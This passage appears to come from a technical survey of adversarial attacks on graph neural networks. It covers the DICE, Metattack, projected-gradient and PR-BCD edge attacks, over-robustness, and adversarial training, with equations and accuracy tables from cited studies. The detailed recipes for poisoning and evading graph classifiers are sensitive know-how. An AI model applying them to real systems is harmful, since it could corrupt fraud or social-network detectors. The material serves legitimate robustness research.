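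$$\sum_{\text{edits }uv}(K_{uu}+K_{vv})\;+\;2\!\!\sum_{\text{edits }uv,\,uv'}\!\!\tau_{uv}\,\tau_{uv'}\,K_{vv'},$$

with $\tau=+1$ for an added edge and $-1$ for a deleted one. The second sum runs over pairs of edits that share a node $u$.

In the two-class model, $K_{vv'}$ is positive for two nodes of the same class and negative otherwise. With $\mu=\sigma=1$, the diagonal entries are 2 and the off-diagonal entries are ±1. Deleting a same-class neighbour and adding a cross-class one at the same node gives 4 + 4 + 2 = 10. Adding one neighbour from each class gives only 4 + 4 − 2 = 6, because the two additions partly cancel. DICE edits at a shared node therefore reinforce each other, which Zhang and colleagues present as a rigorous justification of the heuristic.

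The formula supports a narrower claim, because it measures how far the output moves but not in which direction. Deleting a cross-class neighbour and adding a same-class one also scores 10, although those edits would help the classifier. Only the calculation of the mean, $(2h-1)\mu$, shows that DICE moves the output towards the wrong class. Edits also reinforce each other only when they share a node, and DICE scatters its edits over the graph. The pattern of edits that moves the output furthest depends on the layer. If the layer computes differences between a node and its neighbours instead of sums, edits at a shared node have the largest effect when they are all additions or all deletions.

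For deeper networks the exact formula becomes an upper bound. It assumes that the mixing matrix has a bounded norm, that the nonlinearity does not change faster than some constant rate, and that hidden layers map zero to zero. GCNs with ReLU meet all three conditions. With $L$ layers and $m$ features, the bound for such a GCN is

$$m\prod_{l}\|W^{(l)}\|^2\Big((L-1)\,\|F-F'\|^2\,\mathrm{tr}K+\mathrm{tr}\big((F-F')K(F-F')^{T}\big)\Big).$$

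Only the last term depends on how the edits line up with the classes, and it cannot exceed $\|F-F'\|^2\,\mathrm{tr}K$. It therefore makes up at most half of the expression in brackets for two layers and at most a fifth for five. The bound loosens with depth and grows with the product of the squared weight norms.

A large change in the output need not produce many errors either. Zhang and colleagues built an attack that maximises the class-dependent term and let it edit 1,000 node pairs of Cora, about 19% of the number of edges. GCN accuracy fell from 80.06% to 77.88%, while random edits lowered it to 78.30%. The attack moved the output 14% further than random edits did, but lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points more. The same attack lowered the accuracy of GIN, which sums over neighbours without dividing by degree, from 74.92% to 56.67%, while random edits lowered it to 71.75%.

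A result from 2026 gives an optimal attack in closed form, but for changes to the features only. Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani (2026), in *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks*, remove the nonlinearities from a GCN and cap the sum of squared feature changes at $\gamma$. The change that moves the output most is then

$$\Delta X^{*}=\sqrt{\gamma}\;\frac{\tilde D^{1/2}\mathbf 1}{\|\tilde D^{1/2}\mathbf 1\|}\;w_1^{T},$$

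where $\mathbf 1$ is a vector of ones and $w_1$ is the feature direction that the product of the weight matrices amplifies most. The graph alone determines how much each node changes, in proportion to the square root of its degree. The weights alone determine the direction. This is the separation in the title.

The formula is exact for the linearised network. Mafi and colleagues also state that its value is an upper bound for the real network with ReLU, but this is not true in general for networks with two or more layers. For example, suppose the graph is a single node, its hidden units compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, and the output is their sum. The product of the weights is $1-1=0$, so the linearised network predicts no change when the feature flips from 0 to 1, but the real output also moves from 0 to 1. A gradient attack can also be stronger in practice than the linearised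 optimum. On Cora-ML, a 40-step gradient attack lowered GCN accuracy by 76.2 points, while the linearised optimum lowered it by 57.4 with the same budget.

We can't use the principle to estimate how much harm DICE can do, because its proof relies on the eigenvectors of the normalised adjacency matrix, which an edge edit changes. Mafi and colleagues leave the effect of edge edits as an open question. The principle's emphasis on high-degree nodes is consistent with the earlier finding about low-degree nodes, because a changed feature spreads furthest from a node with many neighbours, while a new edge does the most damage to a node with few.

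### When an edit changes the correct answer

If the edges carry real information about a node's class, enough new edges should change a sensible classifier's prediction. Such a change would not be an error, though every changed prediction has counted as one so far. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, study this on graphs drawn from the two-class model. Because they know how the graphs were generated, they can compute the best possible classifier, which picks the more probable class given the features, the edges and the labels of all other nodes.

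For a new node with feature $x$, and equally many existing nodes in each class, the log-odds in favour of the first class are

$$\frac{2\mu x}{\sigma^2}+(a-b)\,\log\frac{p_{in}(1-p_{out})}{p_{out}(1-p_{in})},$$

where $p_{in}$ and $p_{out}$ are the probabilities of an edge within and between classes. Gosch and colleagues set them to 0.63% and 0.15%, which reproduces Cora's average numbers of same-class and cross-class neighbours in a graph of 1,000 nodes. The logarithm is then 1.44. Every DICE edit at the node, deletion or addition, lowers the log-odds by that amount, and they prove that no other choice of edits flips the best classifier sooner.

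The earlier node, with four neighbours of its own class and one of the other, has log-odds of $2+3\times1.44=6.32$ if its feature equals the class mean and $\mu=\sigma$. Four edits reduce the log-odds to 0.56, and a fifth makes them negative. The simple neighbour average is at chance level after only three edits. The third and fourth edits can therefore mislead the network without changing the best classifier's prediction. From the fifth edit on, a network that keeps its original prediction is wrong by the best classifier's standard.

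Gosch and colleagues call this over-robustness. A network is over-robust at a node if its prediction matches the best classifier's on the clean graph, but some permitted edit changes the best classifier's prediction and not the network's. To measure over-robustness, they count how many edits each prediction withstands, divide by the node's degree, and average over the test nodes. They then repeat the calculation, but stop counting at each node once the best classifier's prediction changes. Over-robustness is the fraction by which this lowers the average.

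Their version of DICE only adds edges. Each connects the target node to a random node of the other class, and the number added is at most the number of neighbours the target originally had. They vary $K$ (here a number, not the matrix above), the distance between the class means in units of $\sigma$. The worked example corresponds to $K=2$. The features-only network ignores the edges.

| $K$ | Nodes whose correct class changes | Over-robustness, GCN | Over-robustness, GAT | Over-robustness, features only |
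|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 76.6% | 34.0% | 32.9% | 43.6% |
| 0.5 | 58.9% | 29.2% | 27.9% | 35.0% |
| 1 | 55.6% | 23.2% | 25.7% | 30.8% |
| 2 | 38.5% | 11.1% | 13.1% | 18.8% |
| 3 | 22.1% | 3.4% | 5.7% | 10.0% |
| 5 | 2.8% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 1.1% |

The features-only network keeps its prediction at every node under the full budget, so its over-robustness is the most that DICE could reveal. An ordinary robustness score would rank it first. As the features become more informative, the best classifier relies less on the edges, so edits change fewer correct answers and the values in all three columns fall. GAT is slightly less over-robust than the GCN when features carry little information and slightly more so from $K=1$ upwards. These results don't suggest that attention uses the edges better overall.

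The high values at small $K$ probably arise because a GCN receives the features of a node's neighbours but not their labels. At $K=0.5$, one node's features are weak evidence of its class, so a new neighbour from the other class barely shifts the average feature values. The GCN's clean accuracy there is 71.5%, against 90.3% for the best classifier. Gosch and colleagues added label propagation, which spreads the known labels along the edges, on top of the GCN's predictions. This raised accuracy to 86.1% and lowered over-robustness under DICE from 29.2% to 20.0%.

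Measured over-robustness also depends on the strength of the attack. Under Nettack, a targeted attack that uses a surrogate model to pick edits, the GCN's over-robustness is 11.4% at $K=0.5$ and 0.8% at $K=2$. A strong attack usually fools the network before the correct answer changes. DICE needs more edits, so the correct answer more often changes first. This can reverse a comparison between methods. Under DICE, label propagation on its own is always the least robust method by the ordinary count, but it is the most robust for $K\le0.5$ when the count stops where the correct answer changes. With the strongest attacks, the two counts rank the methods consistently.

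### Real graphs, where nobody knows the best classifier

Nobody knows the process that generated Cora, so over-robustness there can only be a conjecture. Gosch and colleagues looked for indirect signs on Cora-ML by adding edges between a test node and similar-looking papers from one other class until a GCN changed its prediction. The median paper with a single neighbour withstood more than ten such edges. In the synthetic graphs, as long as edges mattered, the best classifier changed its answer on average after no more edits than the node had neighbours. Gosch and colleagues suspect over-robustness among the predictions that took the most edges to change, and they attribute the GCN's known weakness to the quarter that took the fewest.

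The comparison is limited because Cora-ML has seven classes and thousands of word features, which may be informative enough to justify a prediction against ten odd citations. The meaning of "correct" is also open to question. Adding false citations to a database does not turn a paper on genetic algorithms into a paper on neural networks, and even in the synthetic graph, the node's class was fixed before the attack. The attack changes which class the evidence favours for a classifier that treats every edge as genuine. A defender who suspects tampering has good reason to trust the edges less, so some over-robustness is just caution. The concept of over-robustness fits better where edges record real behaviour. Gosch and colleagues give the example of an attacker who takes over a clean social media account and tries to stay undetected. A network that ignores the account's new connections will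 miss the takeover.

The synthetic results give a rough estimate of DICE's effect on a whole graph. At a perturbation rate of 20%, each Cora node is an endpoint of 0.78 edits on average. If those edits fell on nodes at random and Cora behaved like the synthetic graph, the correct class would change for about 5% of nodes at $K=2$ and 9% at $K=1$. At a rate of 5%, it would change for about 1% and 2%, though an attacker who could place the whole graph's edits anywhere could put far more of them on a single node. Experiments on Cora score every prediction against the original label, so even the best classifier for the synthetic model would appear to lose a few points of accuracy under DICE.

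## Experiments on undefended networks: how far GCN and GAT accuracy falls

The theory explains why cross-class edges lower a network's accuracy, but it can't predict how much a particular graph will lose, because that depends on how informative the features are and which nodes the edits reach. The simplest experiments run DICE at increasing rates against an undefended GCN or GAT.

### DICE on WikiCS and PubMed

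Yan and colleagues ran such a test while evaluating their own spectral filter model. They trained on a random 60% of the nodes, far more than the 20 labels per class that Kipf and Welling used, and split the rest evenly between validation and testing. They gave every model the same automated tuning budget. The table gives test accuracy in percent at each perturbation rate.

| Graph | Network | 0% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 20% |
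|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiCS | GCN | 82.0 | 75.7 | 67.6 | 60.6 | – |
| WikiCS | GAT | 84.2 | 81.8 | 74.7 | 68.1 | – |
| PubMed | GCN | 88.5 | – | 82.8 | 77.6 | 67.4 |
| PubMed | GAT | 88.1 | – | 82.8 | 77.9 | 69.0 |

On PubMed, accuracy falls almost linearly, by about one percentage point for each additional 1% of edges edited, for both networks. At 20%, the GCN's accuracy is below the 71.4% that Veličković and colleagues got on PubMed with a network that ignored the edges and had only 60 labelled nodes. At that level of editing, using the edges probably hurts the GCN more than it helps.

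On WikiCS, a rate of 10% lowers the GCN's accuracy by 21.4 points, about twice the drop on PubMed. One likely reason is that WikiCS starts with a homophily of 0.65, compared with 0.80 for PubMed, so a node's own class has a smaller lead over other classes among its neighbours.

The start of the WikiCS curve is harder to explain. A rate of 1% means about 2,160 edits, or 0.37 edit endpoints per node on average, and lowers homophily by only half a percentage point. Yet the GCN loses 6.3 points at that rate, then another 8.2 as the rate rises from 1% to 5%. BernNet, a spectral network in the same test, loses 6.8 points at 1% and only another 5.1 by 10%. The clean and attacked runs may also have differed in some way besides the DICE edits, such as how the graph was loaded, which could produce such a jump. This is a guess, but the possibility is a reason to trust the slope of the later part of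 the curve more than the first step.

### Why do the PubMed results disagree?

Two other groups measured much smaller drops in accuracy on PubMed. In *Kernel-Complexity Edge Sanitization for Training-Free Defense against Structural Graph Attacks*, Jia, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran DICE at a rate of 25% to test a method for pruning suspicious edges. The accuracy of their undefended GCN fell only from 85.7% to 81.7%. Zügner and Günnemann (2019) ran DICE on PubMed at 5%, and GCN accuracy fell from 86.2% to 84.7%.

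| Test | Rate | Network | Clean | After DICE | Points lost per 1% of edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | 5% | GCN | 88.5 | 82.8 | 1.15 |
| Yan and colleagues | 20% | GCN | 88.5 | 67.4 | 1.05 |
| Yan and colleagues | 20% | GAT | 88.1 | 69.0 | 0.95 |
| Zügner and Günnemann | 5% | GCN | 86.2 | 84.7 | 0.30 |
| Jia and colleagues | 25% | GCN | 85.7 | 81.7 | 0.16 |
| Jia and colleagues | 25% | GAT | 84.9 | 76.9 | 0.32 |

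At the same rate of 5%, the GCN in the 2026 spectral study lost nearly four times as many accuracy points as the one in the 2019 study. Random variation between runs is far too small to explain this, so the difference must come from how the groups ran the attack or trained the networks.

The timing of the edits is a plausible cause. Jia and colleagues edit the graph before training, as do Zügner and Günnemann, so their tests are poisoning attacks. Yan and colleagues do not state whether they retrain. If they kept the weights from the clean graph, their networks could not have adjusted to the new mix of neighbours. The very low accuracy at 20% fits this explanation. If they did retrain, a GCN with almost 12,000 labels did worse than a features-only network with 60. That is possible, because a GCN always mixes in its neighbours' features, but it would be surprising.

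The groups may also have counted edges differently. Yan and colleagues list 88,648 edges for PubMed, exactly twice the usual figure of 44,324. If they computed the budget from the larger number, a rate of 20% allowed about 17,700 edits, or 40% of the real edges. This would explain only part of the gap, because their 10% test would then have a real rate of 20%, and GCN accuracy fell 10.9 points in that test, compared with 4.0 points at 25% for Jia and colleagues.

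The data split is a less likely explanation. Zügner and Günnemann labelled 10% of the nodes, and Jia and colleagues seem to have used relatively few labels too, since their GCN had similar clean accuracy. It is also hard to see why more labels would make a network more fragile.

The attacks may differ too. Yan and colleagues credit DICE to the paper that introduced Nettack, not to Waniek and colleagues, and do not describe how they ran it. A version that only added edges would be slightly stronger, according to the earlier homophily arithmetic. Zügner and Günnemann applied their limit on changes to the degree distribution to DICE, which could have weakened it, but lifting this limit for their own attack on Citeseer hardly changed the damage.

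Fixed weights and a doubled edge count together could explain most of the disagreement, but the published details are not enough to tell. Settling the question would require testing the same networks, with and without retraining, on one set of DICE-edited PubMed graphs. For now, a claim that accuracy on PubMed falls four or twenty-one points under DICE is incomplete unless it names the experiment.

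### Is GAT more robust than GCN?

On WikiCS, GAT starts 2.2 points ahead of the GCN and is 7.5 points ahead at a rate of 10%. Yan and colleagues found a smaller shift towards GAT on PubMed, from 0.4 points behind the GCN to 1.6 ahead. But Jia and colleagues found that GAT lost more accuracy than the GCN on PubMed, 8.0 points compared with 4.0.

Results on other graphs are also mixed. With DICE at 25%, GAT lost less accuracy than the GCN on Polblogs (18.3 points against 24.2) and slightly less on Cora (6.8 against 7.5), but more on Citeseer (6.1 against 4.8). On a graph called Flickr, GAT lost nothing and the GCN lost 4.5 points, although GAT was more than eight points less accurate before the attack. The networks for this graph have nine outputs, so it cannot be the seven-class Flickr graph described earlier.

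GAT therefore isn't reliably more robust to DICE. Its clearest advantages are on WikiCS and Polblogs, where nodes have about 37 and 27 neighbours on average, compared with fewer than five on Cora, Citeseer and PubMed. This fits the theory, because the proofs in favour of attention assume dense graphs. With more neighbours, attention can also shift weight away from a bad one without relying on only two or three others. But two dense graphs are not enough to establish the pattern, and Polblogs has no node features for the attention scores to compare.

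### How Metattack chooses its edges

DICE picks edges at random, whereas gradient-guided attacks estimate how much each possible edit would degrade a model's performance and choose the most harmful ones. The best-known poisoning attack of this kind is Metattack, by Zügner and Günnemann.

Metattack tries to solve the two-level problem described earlier, in which the attacker edits the graph and the defender then trains on it. The attacker wants a high loss on the unlabelled nodes but does not know their labels. In the strongest version, the attacker first trains a surrogate on the clean graph and treats its predictions as the true labels. Let $\mathcal L_{self}$ be the loss on the unlabelled nodes, measured against these predicted labels. The attack then repeats the following steps:

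1. Start the surrogate from random weights and train it on the current graph for $T$ gradient steps. The experiments use $T=100$.
2. Calculate how $\mathcal L_{self}$ after training would respond to a small change in each entry of the adjacency matrix.
3. Make the single edit with the highest estimated effect, as long as it respects the constraints.
4. Go back to step 1 until the budget runs out.

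The second step is the difficult one, because the weights also depend on the graph. Each training step with learning rate $\alpha$ computes

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\alpha\,\nabla_{\theta}\mathcal L_{train}(\theta_t;A),$$

so a change in $A$ alters every set of weights from $\theta_1$ to $\theta_T$. The full derivative, called the meta-gradient, has two parts:

$$\frac{d\mathcal L_{self}}{dA}=\frac{\partial\mathcal L_{self}}{\partial A}+\frac{\partial\mathcal L_{self}}{\partial\theta_T}\,\frac{d\theta_T}{dA}.$$

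The first part is the direct effect of the edit on the predictions, with the weights held fixed. The second is the effect through training, which the attack calculates by applying the chain rule backwards through all $T$ training steps. The name comes from meta-learning, which uses the same calculation to tune settings such as the learning rate. Metattack treats the graph as the setting and tunes it to make the result worse.

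An entry of $A$ can only change from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, so the attack converts the gradient into a score for a whole flip:

$$S(u,v)=\frac{d\mathcal L_{self}}{dA_{uv}}\,(1-2A_{uv}).$$

If the derivative is +0.8 for an unconnected pair, adding the edge should raise the loss, and the score is 0.8. If it is −0.5 for a connected pair, deleting the edge should raise the loss, and the score is 0.5. A connected pair with a derivative of +0.9 scores −0.9, because deleting that edge would help the defender. The scores are estimates, since a derivative describes a tiny change and a flip is a large one. This is one reason to retrain the surrogate and recalculate the scores after every edit.

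The meta-gradient attack needs to account for how edge changes affect the loss through training. Zügner and Günnemann tested a version that uses only the direct effect. On Cora-ML at a rate of 5%, it raised the GCN's error rate from 16.6% to 17.2%, while DICE raised it to 18.0% and the full meta-gradient raised it to 24.5%.

Another experiment separated the effect of training on the edited graph from the effect of predicting on it, using Metattack at a rate of 25%. Weights trained on the clean graph reached 85% accuracy on that graph and 83% on the edited one. Weights trained on the edited graph reached only 52% on the clean one. Metattack therefore does most of its damage by making the network learn bad weights. An evasion test, which applies the edits only after training, would have shown a drop of only about two percentage points.

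The attack takes a lot of computation and memory because it needs a gradient for every pair of nodes and has to store the surrogate's whole training history. Zügner and Günnemann put the limit at about 20,000 nodes on an ordinary graphics card. They offer approximations that add up gradients over the training steps instead of differentiating through them. On PubMed, which is close to this limit in size, one approximation raised the GCN's error rate from 13.8% to 16.4% at a perturbation rate of 5%, only slightly more than the 15.3% under DICE.

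### Projected gradient descent and PR-BCD

Metattack picks edits one at a time, so it never re-evaluates an edit as part of a combination. Projected gradient descent adjusts all the edits together. It gives each pair of nodes a value $p_{uv}$ between 0 and 1 that represents a partial flip. A value of 0.3 turns a missing edge into an edge of weight 0.3 and reduces an existing edge to a weight of 0.7. With weighted edges, the attacker can follow the gradient in small steps.

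After each step, the values may exceed the budget $\Delta$ or leave the range from 0 to 1. A projection corrects this by subtracting the same amount $\lambda$ from every value and cutting the results off at 0 and 1:

$$p_{uv}\leftarrow\min\big(1,\max(0,\,p_{uv}-\lambda)\big),\qquad\text{with }\lambda\text{ chosen so that }\sum p_{uv}=\Delta.$$

If the values add up to no more than the budget after the cut-offs, $\lambda$ is zero. Suppose the budget is two edits and four pairs have the values 1.3, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 after a gradient step. Subtracting $\lambda = 0.25$ and applying the cut-offs gives 1, 0.65, 0.35 and 0, which add up to two. Pairs whose values the gradient keeps raising strongly stay above zero, and the others shrink to zero.

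At the end, the attack has to convert its fractional values into whole edge edits. It treats the values as probabilities, draws several sets of edits, discards those over budget and keeps the most harmful set. It can also take the $\Delta$ node pairs with the highest values.

The basic projected gradient descent attack is an evasion attack, because the model's weights stay fixed. A poisoning version called MINMAX alternates between training the model and adjusting the edges, so the edge changes have to remain harmful as the model adapts to them.

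Both versions need a value for every pair of nodes, which rules out large graphs. On ogbn-arxiv there are 14.3 billion pairs, and storing one ordinary four-byte number for each would take 57 gigabytes. Projected randomised block coordinate descent (PR-BCD) gets around this by working on a small random sample of pairs, called a block. A block of a million pairs needs only four megabytes for its values. The attack proceeds as follows:

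1. Draw a random block of pairs and set their values close to zero.
2. Take a gradient step on those values and project them back into the budget.
3. Discard the pairs whose values remain near zero and replace them with new random pairs.
4. After a set number of rounds, stop replacing pairs and only refine the values of those that remain.
5. Draw the final edits as in ordinary projected gradient descent.

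PR-BCD never evaluates most of the node pairs in a large graph, but it only needs to find enough good edits to fill the budget, not the best ones. A greedy version, GR-BCD, uses part of the budget in each round to flip the best pairs in the current block. It needs less tuning but rarely reverses an early mistake. Another variant, LR-BCD, also limits the number of edits at each node.

The choice of loss matters for all of these attacks. Networks usually train with cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. Suppose a network gives one node's correct class a probability of 0.10. Lowering it to 0.01 raises the loss by 2.30 but causes no new error, because the node was already misclassified. In a two-class graph, lowering another node's probability from 0.55 to 0.45 raises the loss by only 0.20 but causes an error. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy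 can therefore waste much of the budget on nodes that are already misclassified.

A better choice is to measure the margin between the score of the correct class and the highest score of any other class, and to maximise

$$-\tanh\big(z_{correct}-\max_{c\neq correct}z_c\big),$$

where $z_c$ is the network's raw score for class $c$. This function is steep near a margin of zero and flat far from it, so the attack concentrates on nodes whose predictions are close to changing. A weak result for a gradient attack may therefore reflect a poor choice of loss and not a robust network.

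### The damage compared with DICE

The 2019 experiments show how much an attack gains by choosing edges carefully. Zügner and Günnemann labelled 10% of the nodes, attacked five splits and trained each network ten times per attack. The table gives the GCN's loss of accuracy in percentage points. Only DICE had the labels of the test nodes.

| Graph | Attack | 1% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | DICE | 0.0 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
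| Cora-ML | Metattack | 0.4 | 7.9 | 17.9 |
| Citeseer | DICE | −0.1 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Citeseer | Metattack | 0.7 | 6.1 | 10.1 |
| Polblogs | DICE | 1.3 | 4.8 | 8.0 |
| Polblogs | Metattack | 5.0 | 16.1 | 19.7 |

At a 10% rate, Metattack does about six times as much damage as DICE on Cora-ML and eight times as much on Citeseer. The ratio is only about 2.5 on Polblogs, where DICE is fairly effective. At 1%, neither attack clearly hurts the GCN on the two citation graphs.

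Jia and colleagues report more recent figures at a rate of 25%, again with the edits made before training. Each cell gives GCN accuracy, then GAT accuracy. The random attack adds and deletes edges without regard to class.

| Graph | Clean | Random | DICE | MINMAX | Metattack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polblogs | 95.7 / 95.4 | 81.3 / 85.0 | 71.5 / 77.1 | 70.1 / 68.0 | 63.1 / 63.6 |
| Cora | 83.7 / 83.9 | 77.6 / 79.2 | 76.2 / 77.1 | 60.7 / 61.3 | 53.1 / 58.4 |
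| Citeseer | 72.5 / 72.7 | 70.4 / 69.3 | 67.7 / 66.6 | 66.3 / 67.5 | 57.6 / 61.2 |
| PubMed | 85.7 / 84.9 | 84.1 / 81.0 | 81.7 / 76.9 | 55.7 / 60.0 | 46.1 / 49.7 |
| Flickr (nine classes) | 56.2 / 47.8 | 62.8 / 60.8 | 51.7 / 48.1 | 14.6 / 11.7 | 36.9 / 37.3 |

The gap between DICE and Metattack is widest on PubMed, where the GCN loses 4.0 points under DICE and 39.6 under Metattack. PubMed has the largest loss under Metattack, but testing with DICE alone would make it look like the safest of the four graphs on which the edges help.

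On Cora, DICE lowers accuracy only slightly more than random edits do, which is consistent with the earlier calculation for seven classes. On Polblogs, which has two classes, using the labels to choose edits lowers the GCN's accuracy by almost ten points more than random editing does.

Gradient-based attacks such as MINMAX are not always stronger than DICE. On Citeseer, MINMAX lowers the GCN's accuracy only slightly more than DICE does, and lowers GAT's slightly less. On Flickr, MINMAX is by far the strongest attack and leaves GAT at 11.7% accuracy, about what random guessing among nine equally common classes would give. Flickr is also the only graph where random edits raise accuracy. Its original edges seem to lower accuracy, since methods that prune edges also improve it on the clean graph.

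GAT does better than the GCN under Metattack on all five graphs, though by less than one point on Polblogs and Flickr. This is weak evidence that attention helps, because Metattack normally chooses its edges using a simplified GCN as the surrogate, and some of the damage may not carry over to GAT. An attack using GAT's gradients would be a fairer test.

On ogbn-arxiv, Jia and colleagues used PR-BCD instead of Metattack, which could not run on a graph that large. Without an attack, GCN reached 67.5% accuracy and GAT reached 66.5%. At a perturbation rate of 10%, both fell below 54%. Large graphs can therefore still be vulnerable even when older gradient attacks require too much computation to run on them.

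### Where the edits do most damage

DICE could have made most of Metattack's edits, so Metattack's advantage must come largely from which node pairs it selects. Zügner and Günnemann compared the edges Metattack added with the original ones and found no clear difference in node degree or edge centrality. Metattack had only a slight tendency to connect nodes that had few neighbours and were far apart.

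*Black-box Gradient Attack on Graph Neural Networks* finds a much clearer pattern in Metattack's edits, which cluster around the training nodes. In a test on Cora with 10% of the nodes in the training set, the local perturbation rate among training nodes exceeded 100% once the overall rate reached 20%, meaning that Metattack made more edits between pairs of training nodes than there were original edges between them. At an overall rate of 25%, the same was true of pairs with only one node in the training set.

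This pattern follows from the meta-gradient, not from an explicit rule in Metattack. The training loss covers only the labelled nodes, and a two-layer GCN computes their predictions from nodes at most two steps away. Edits further out can change individual test predictions but have little effect on the weights.

In the DICE experiment described earlier, concentrating random edits at the training nodes caused 56% more errors at a rate of 50%, which suggests that this placement matters by itself.

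This version of Cora has 2,485 nodes, about 248 of them in the training set, and 5,069 edges, so a rate of 50% means about 2,530 edits.

| Average number of edits at each node | Spread over the graph | Concentrated near training nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Training nodes | 2.0 | 11.2 |
| All other nodes | 2.0 | 1.0 |

The concentrated attack made only half as many edits at nodes outside the training set, which include all the test nodes, but still caused more errors among them. At this edit rate, corrupting the GCN's training examples does more harm than corrupting the neighbourhoods it uses for prediction.

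A similar count may explain why placement made little difference at low rates. With a budget of 5%, the concentrated version makes about 1.1 edits per training node, against 0.2 for the other version, which presumably leaves the GCN enough intact examples to learn reasonable weights. Placement near the training nodes therefore can't fully explain why Metattack is so much stronger than DICE at 5%, and the exact choice of edges must matter as well.

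This advantage also exists only in poisoning attacks. If the model's weights are already fixed, edits can't affect training, so an attacker does better to edit edges near the test nodes.

The defender can exploit the clustering by training on other nodes. In the same paper, Metattack at a rate of 10% left a GCN with 71.6% accuracy on Cora. Swapping the training and validation sets, which were the same size, raised accuracy to 81.2%. At a rate of 20%, the swap raised it from 55.9% to 80.5%. An attacker who expected the swap could target both sets.

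In a further experiment, the attacker did not know the training set and used groups found by a clustering algorithm in place of true labels. The attacker also could not connect nodes with almost no features in common. Each test then drew a new random training set. The table gives the GCN's error rate in percent at a perturbation rate of 20%.

| Graph | Random additions | DICE | Metattack |
|---|---|---|---|
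| Cora | 21.3 | 21.4 | 22.6 |
| Citeseer | 27.3 | 27.9 | 27.2 |
| Cora-ML | 24.8 | 25.8 | 28.1 |

In this setting, Metattack is only slightly stronger than DICE on Cora and slightly weaker on Citeseer. With knowledge of the training set, it produced a 44% error rate on Cora at the same perturbation rate. Some of the difference must come from the missing labels and the extra restriction on edits. But the swap changed neither of these, and its results suggest that much of Metattack's strength depends on knowing which nodes the defender will train on.

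## Experiments with adversarial training

An ordinary GCN or GAT never meets a hostile edge during training. Adversarial training changes that by attacking the network throughout training and fitting its weights to the attacked graphs. The objective is

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\tilde G\in\mathcal B(G)}\;\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ell\big(f_\theta(\tilde G)_i,\,y_i\big),$$

where $\mathcal B(G)$ is the set of graphs that the attacker can reach from the clean graph $G$ within the budget, $m$ is the number of labelled nodes and $\ell$ is the loss. The inner maximum is the most harmful set of edits against the current weights $\theta$. The outer minimum is the choice of weights that keeps the loss low even under those edits.

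Adversarial training defends against evasion, where the attacker edits the graph after the defender has set the model's weights. In Metattack, the attacker edits the graph first and the defender then trains on the edited graph. Results from adversarial training therefore do not carry over to the poisoning tests in the previous section.

The inner maximum is as hard to compute as the best possible attack, so researchers approximate it with a loop:

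1. Train on the clean graph for a few steps.
2. Run a gradient attack, such as projected gradient descent or PR-BCD, against the current weights.
3. Update the weights once on the attacked graph.
4. Go back to step 2 and attack the new weights.

The defender edits the graph repeatedly during training because each update to the network changes which edits do the most harm. If the defender edited the graph only once, the network could adapt to that one set of edits.

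### The first results

*Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) introduced an edge attack based on projected gradient descent and used it to train a GCN. On Cora, with a budget of 5% of the edges, the attack raised the error rate of an ordinary GCN from 18.2% to 28.0%, but that of the adversarially trained GCN only from 18.1% to 22.0%. On Citeseer, adversarial training lowered the error rate under attack from 36.0% to 32.2%. It did not reduce clean accuracy on either dataset.

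They then varied the budgets of the training attack and the test attack separately. The table gives error rates on Cora in percent.

| Budget of the test attack | Ordinary training | Trained at 5% | Trained at 10% | Trained at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 18.1 | 18.2 | 19.0 | 21.3 |
| 5% | 27.9 | 22.0 | 23.9 | 26.5 |
| 10% | 32.7 | 32.1 | 26.4 | 31.0 |
| 20% | 40.2 | 40.1 | 36.3 | 33.5 |

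The protection nearly vanishes once the attack exceeds the training budget. Under a 10% attack, a GCN trained at 5% makes almost as many errors as a GCN with no defence. A larger training budget also has drawbacks. The GCN trained at 20% loses 3.2 points of clean accuracy, and a 5% attack hurts it more than it hurts the one trained at 5%. A network that had learned to discount suspicious edges in general would probably show a smoother pattern.

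### Perfect robustness by memory

Four years later, Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023) argued in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* that evasion tests like these measure the wrong thing in the transductive setting, where the defender still has the clean graph from training.

Such a defender can ignore every edited version and run the network on a saved copy of the clean graph. No edit can then change any prediction, so the network keeps its accuracy on the clean graph.

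This trick is also an optimal solution to the min-max problem. Let $L(\theta)$ be the number of errors on the clean graph and $L_{adv}(\theta)$ the number under the worst permitted edits. The proof takes three steps:

1. The attacker may choose to edit nothing, so $L_{adv}(\theta)\ge L(\theta)$ for every network.
2. A network with a saved copy makes the same errors with or without an attack, so for this network $L_{adv}(\theta)=L(\theta)$.
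3. If ordinary training has found the weights with the lowest possible $L$, no other network can have a lower $L_{adv}$.

A defender could thus reach the best possible score without any adversarial training, so a high score in a transductive evasion test doesn't show that a network can handle tampered edges around a node it has never seen.

The argument fails in the inductive setting, where a saved copy can restore the edges between old nodes but not the edges of new test nodes.

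### How much comes from self-training

A network can memorise answers without storing the graph. According to Gosch and colleagues, earlier work combined adversarial training with self-training, which has two stages. A first model trains on the labelled nodes and predicts a label for every other node. A second model then starts from random weights and trains on all nodes, using the true labels where they exist and the predicted ones elsewhere. With both methods together, the objective becomes

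$$\min_\theta\max_{\tilde G\in\mathcal B(G)}\Big\{\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ell\big(f_\theta(\tilde G)_i,y_i\big)+\sum_{i=m+1}^{n}\ell\big(f_\theta(\tilde G)_i,f_{\theta'}(G)_i\big)\Big\},$$

where $\theta'$ are the weights of the first model and $n$ is the number of nodes.

In the second sum, the predicted labels come from the clean graph $G$. On Cora, self-training expands the training set from 140 nodes to the whole graph, including the test nodes. The second model therefore learns the label that the first model predicted for each test node before any attack. An attacker who edits only edges leaves the node's features intact, so a model that has learned to associate those features with the label can still predict it after the attack.

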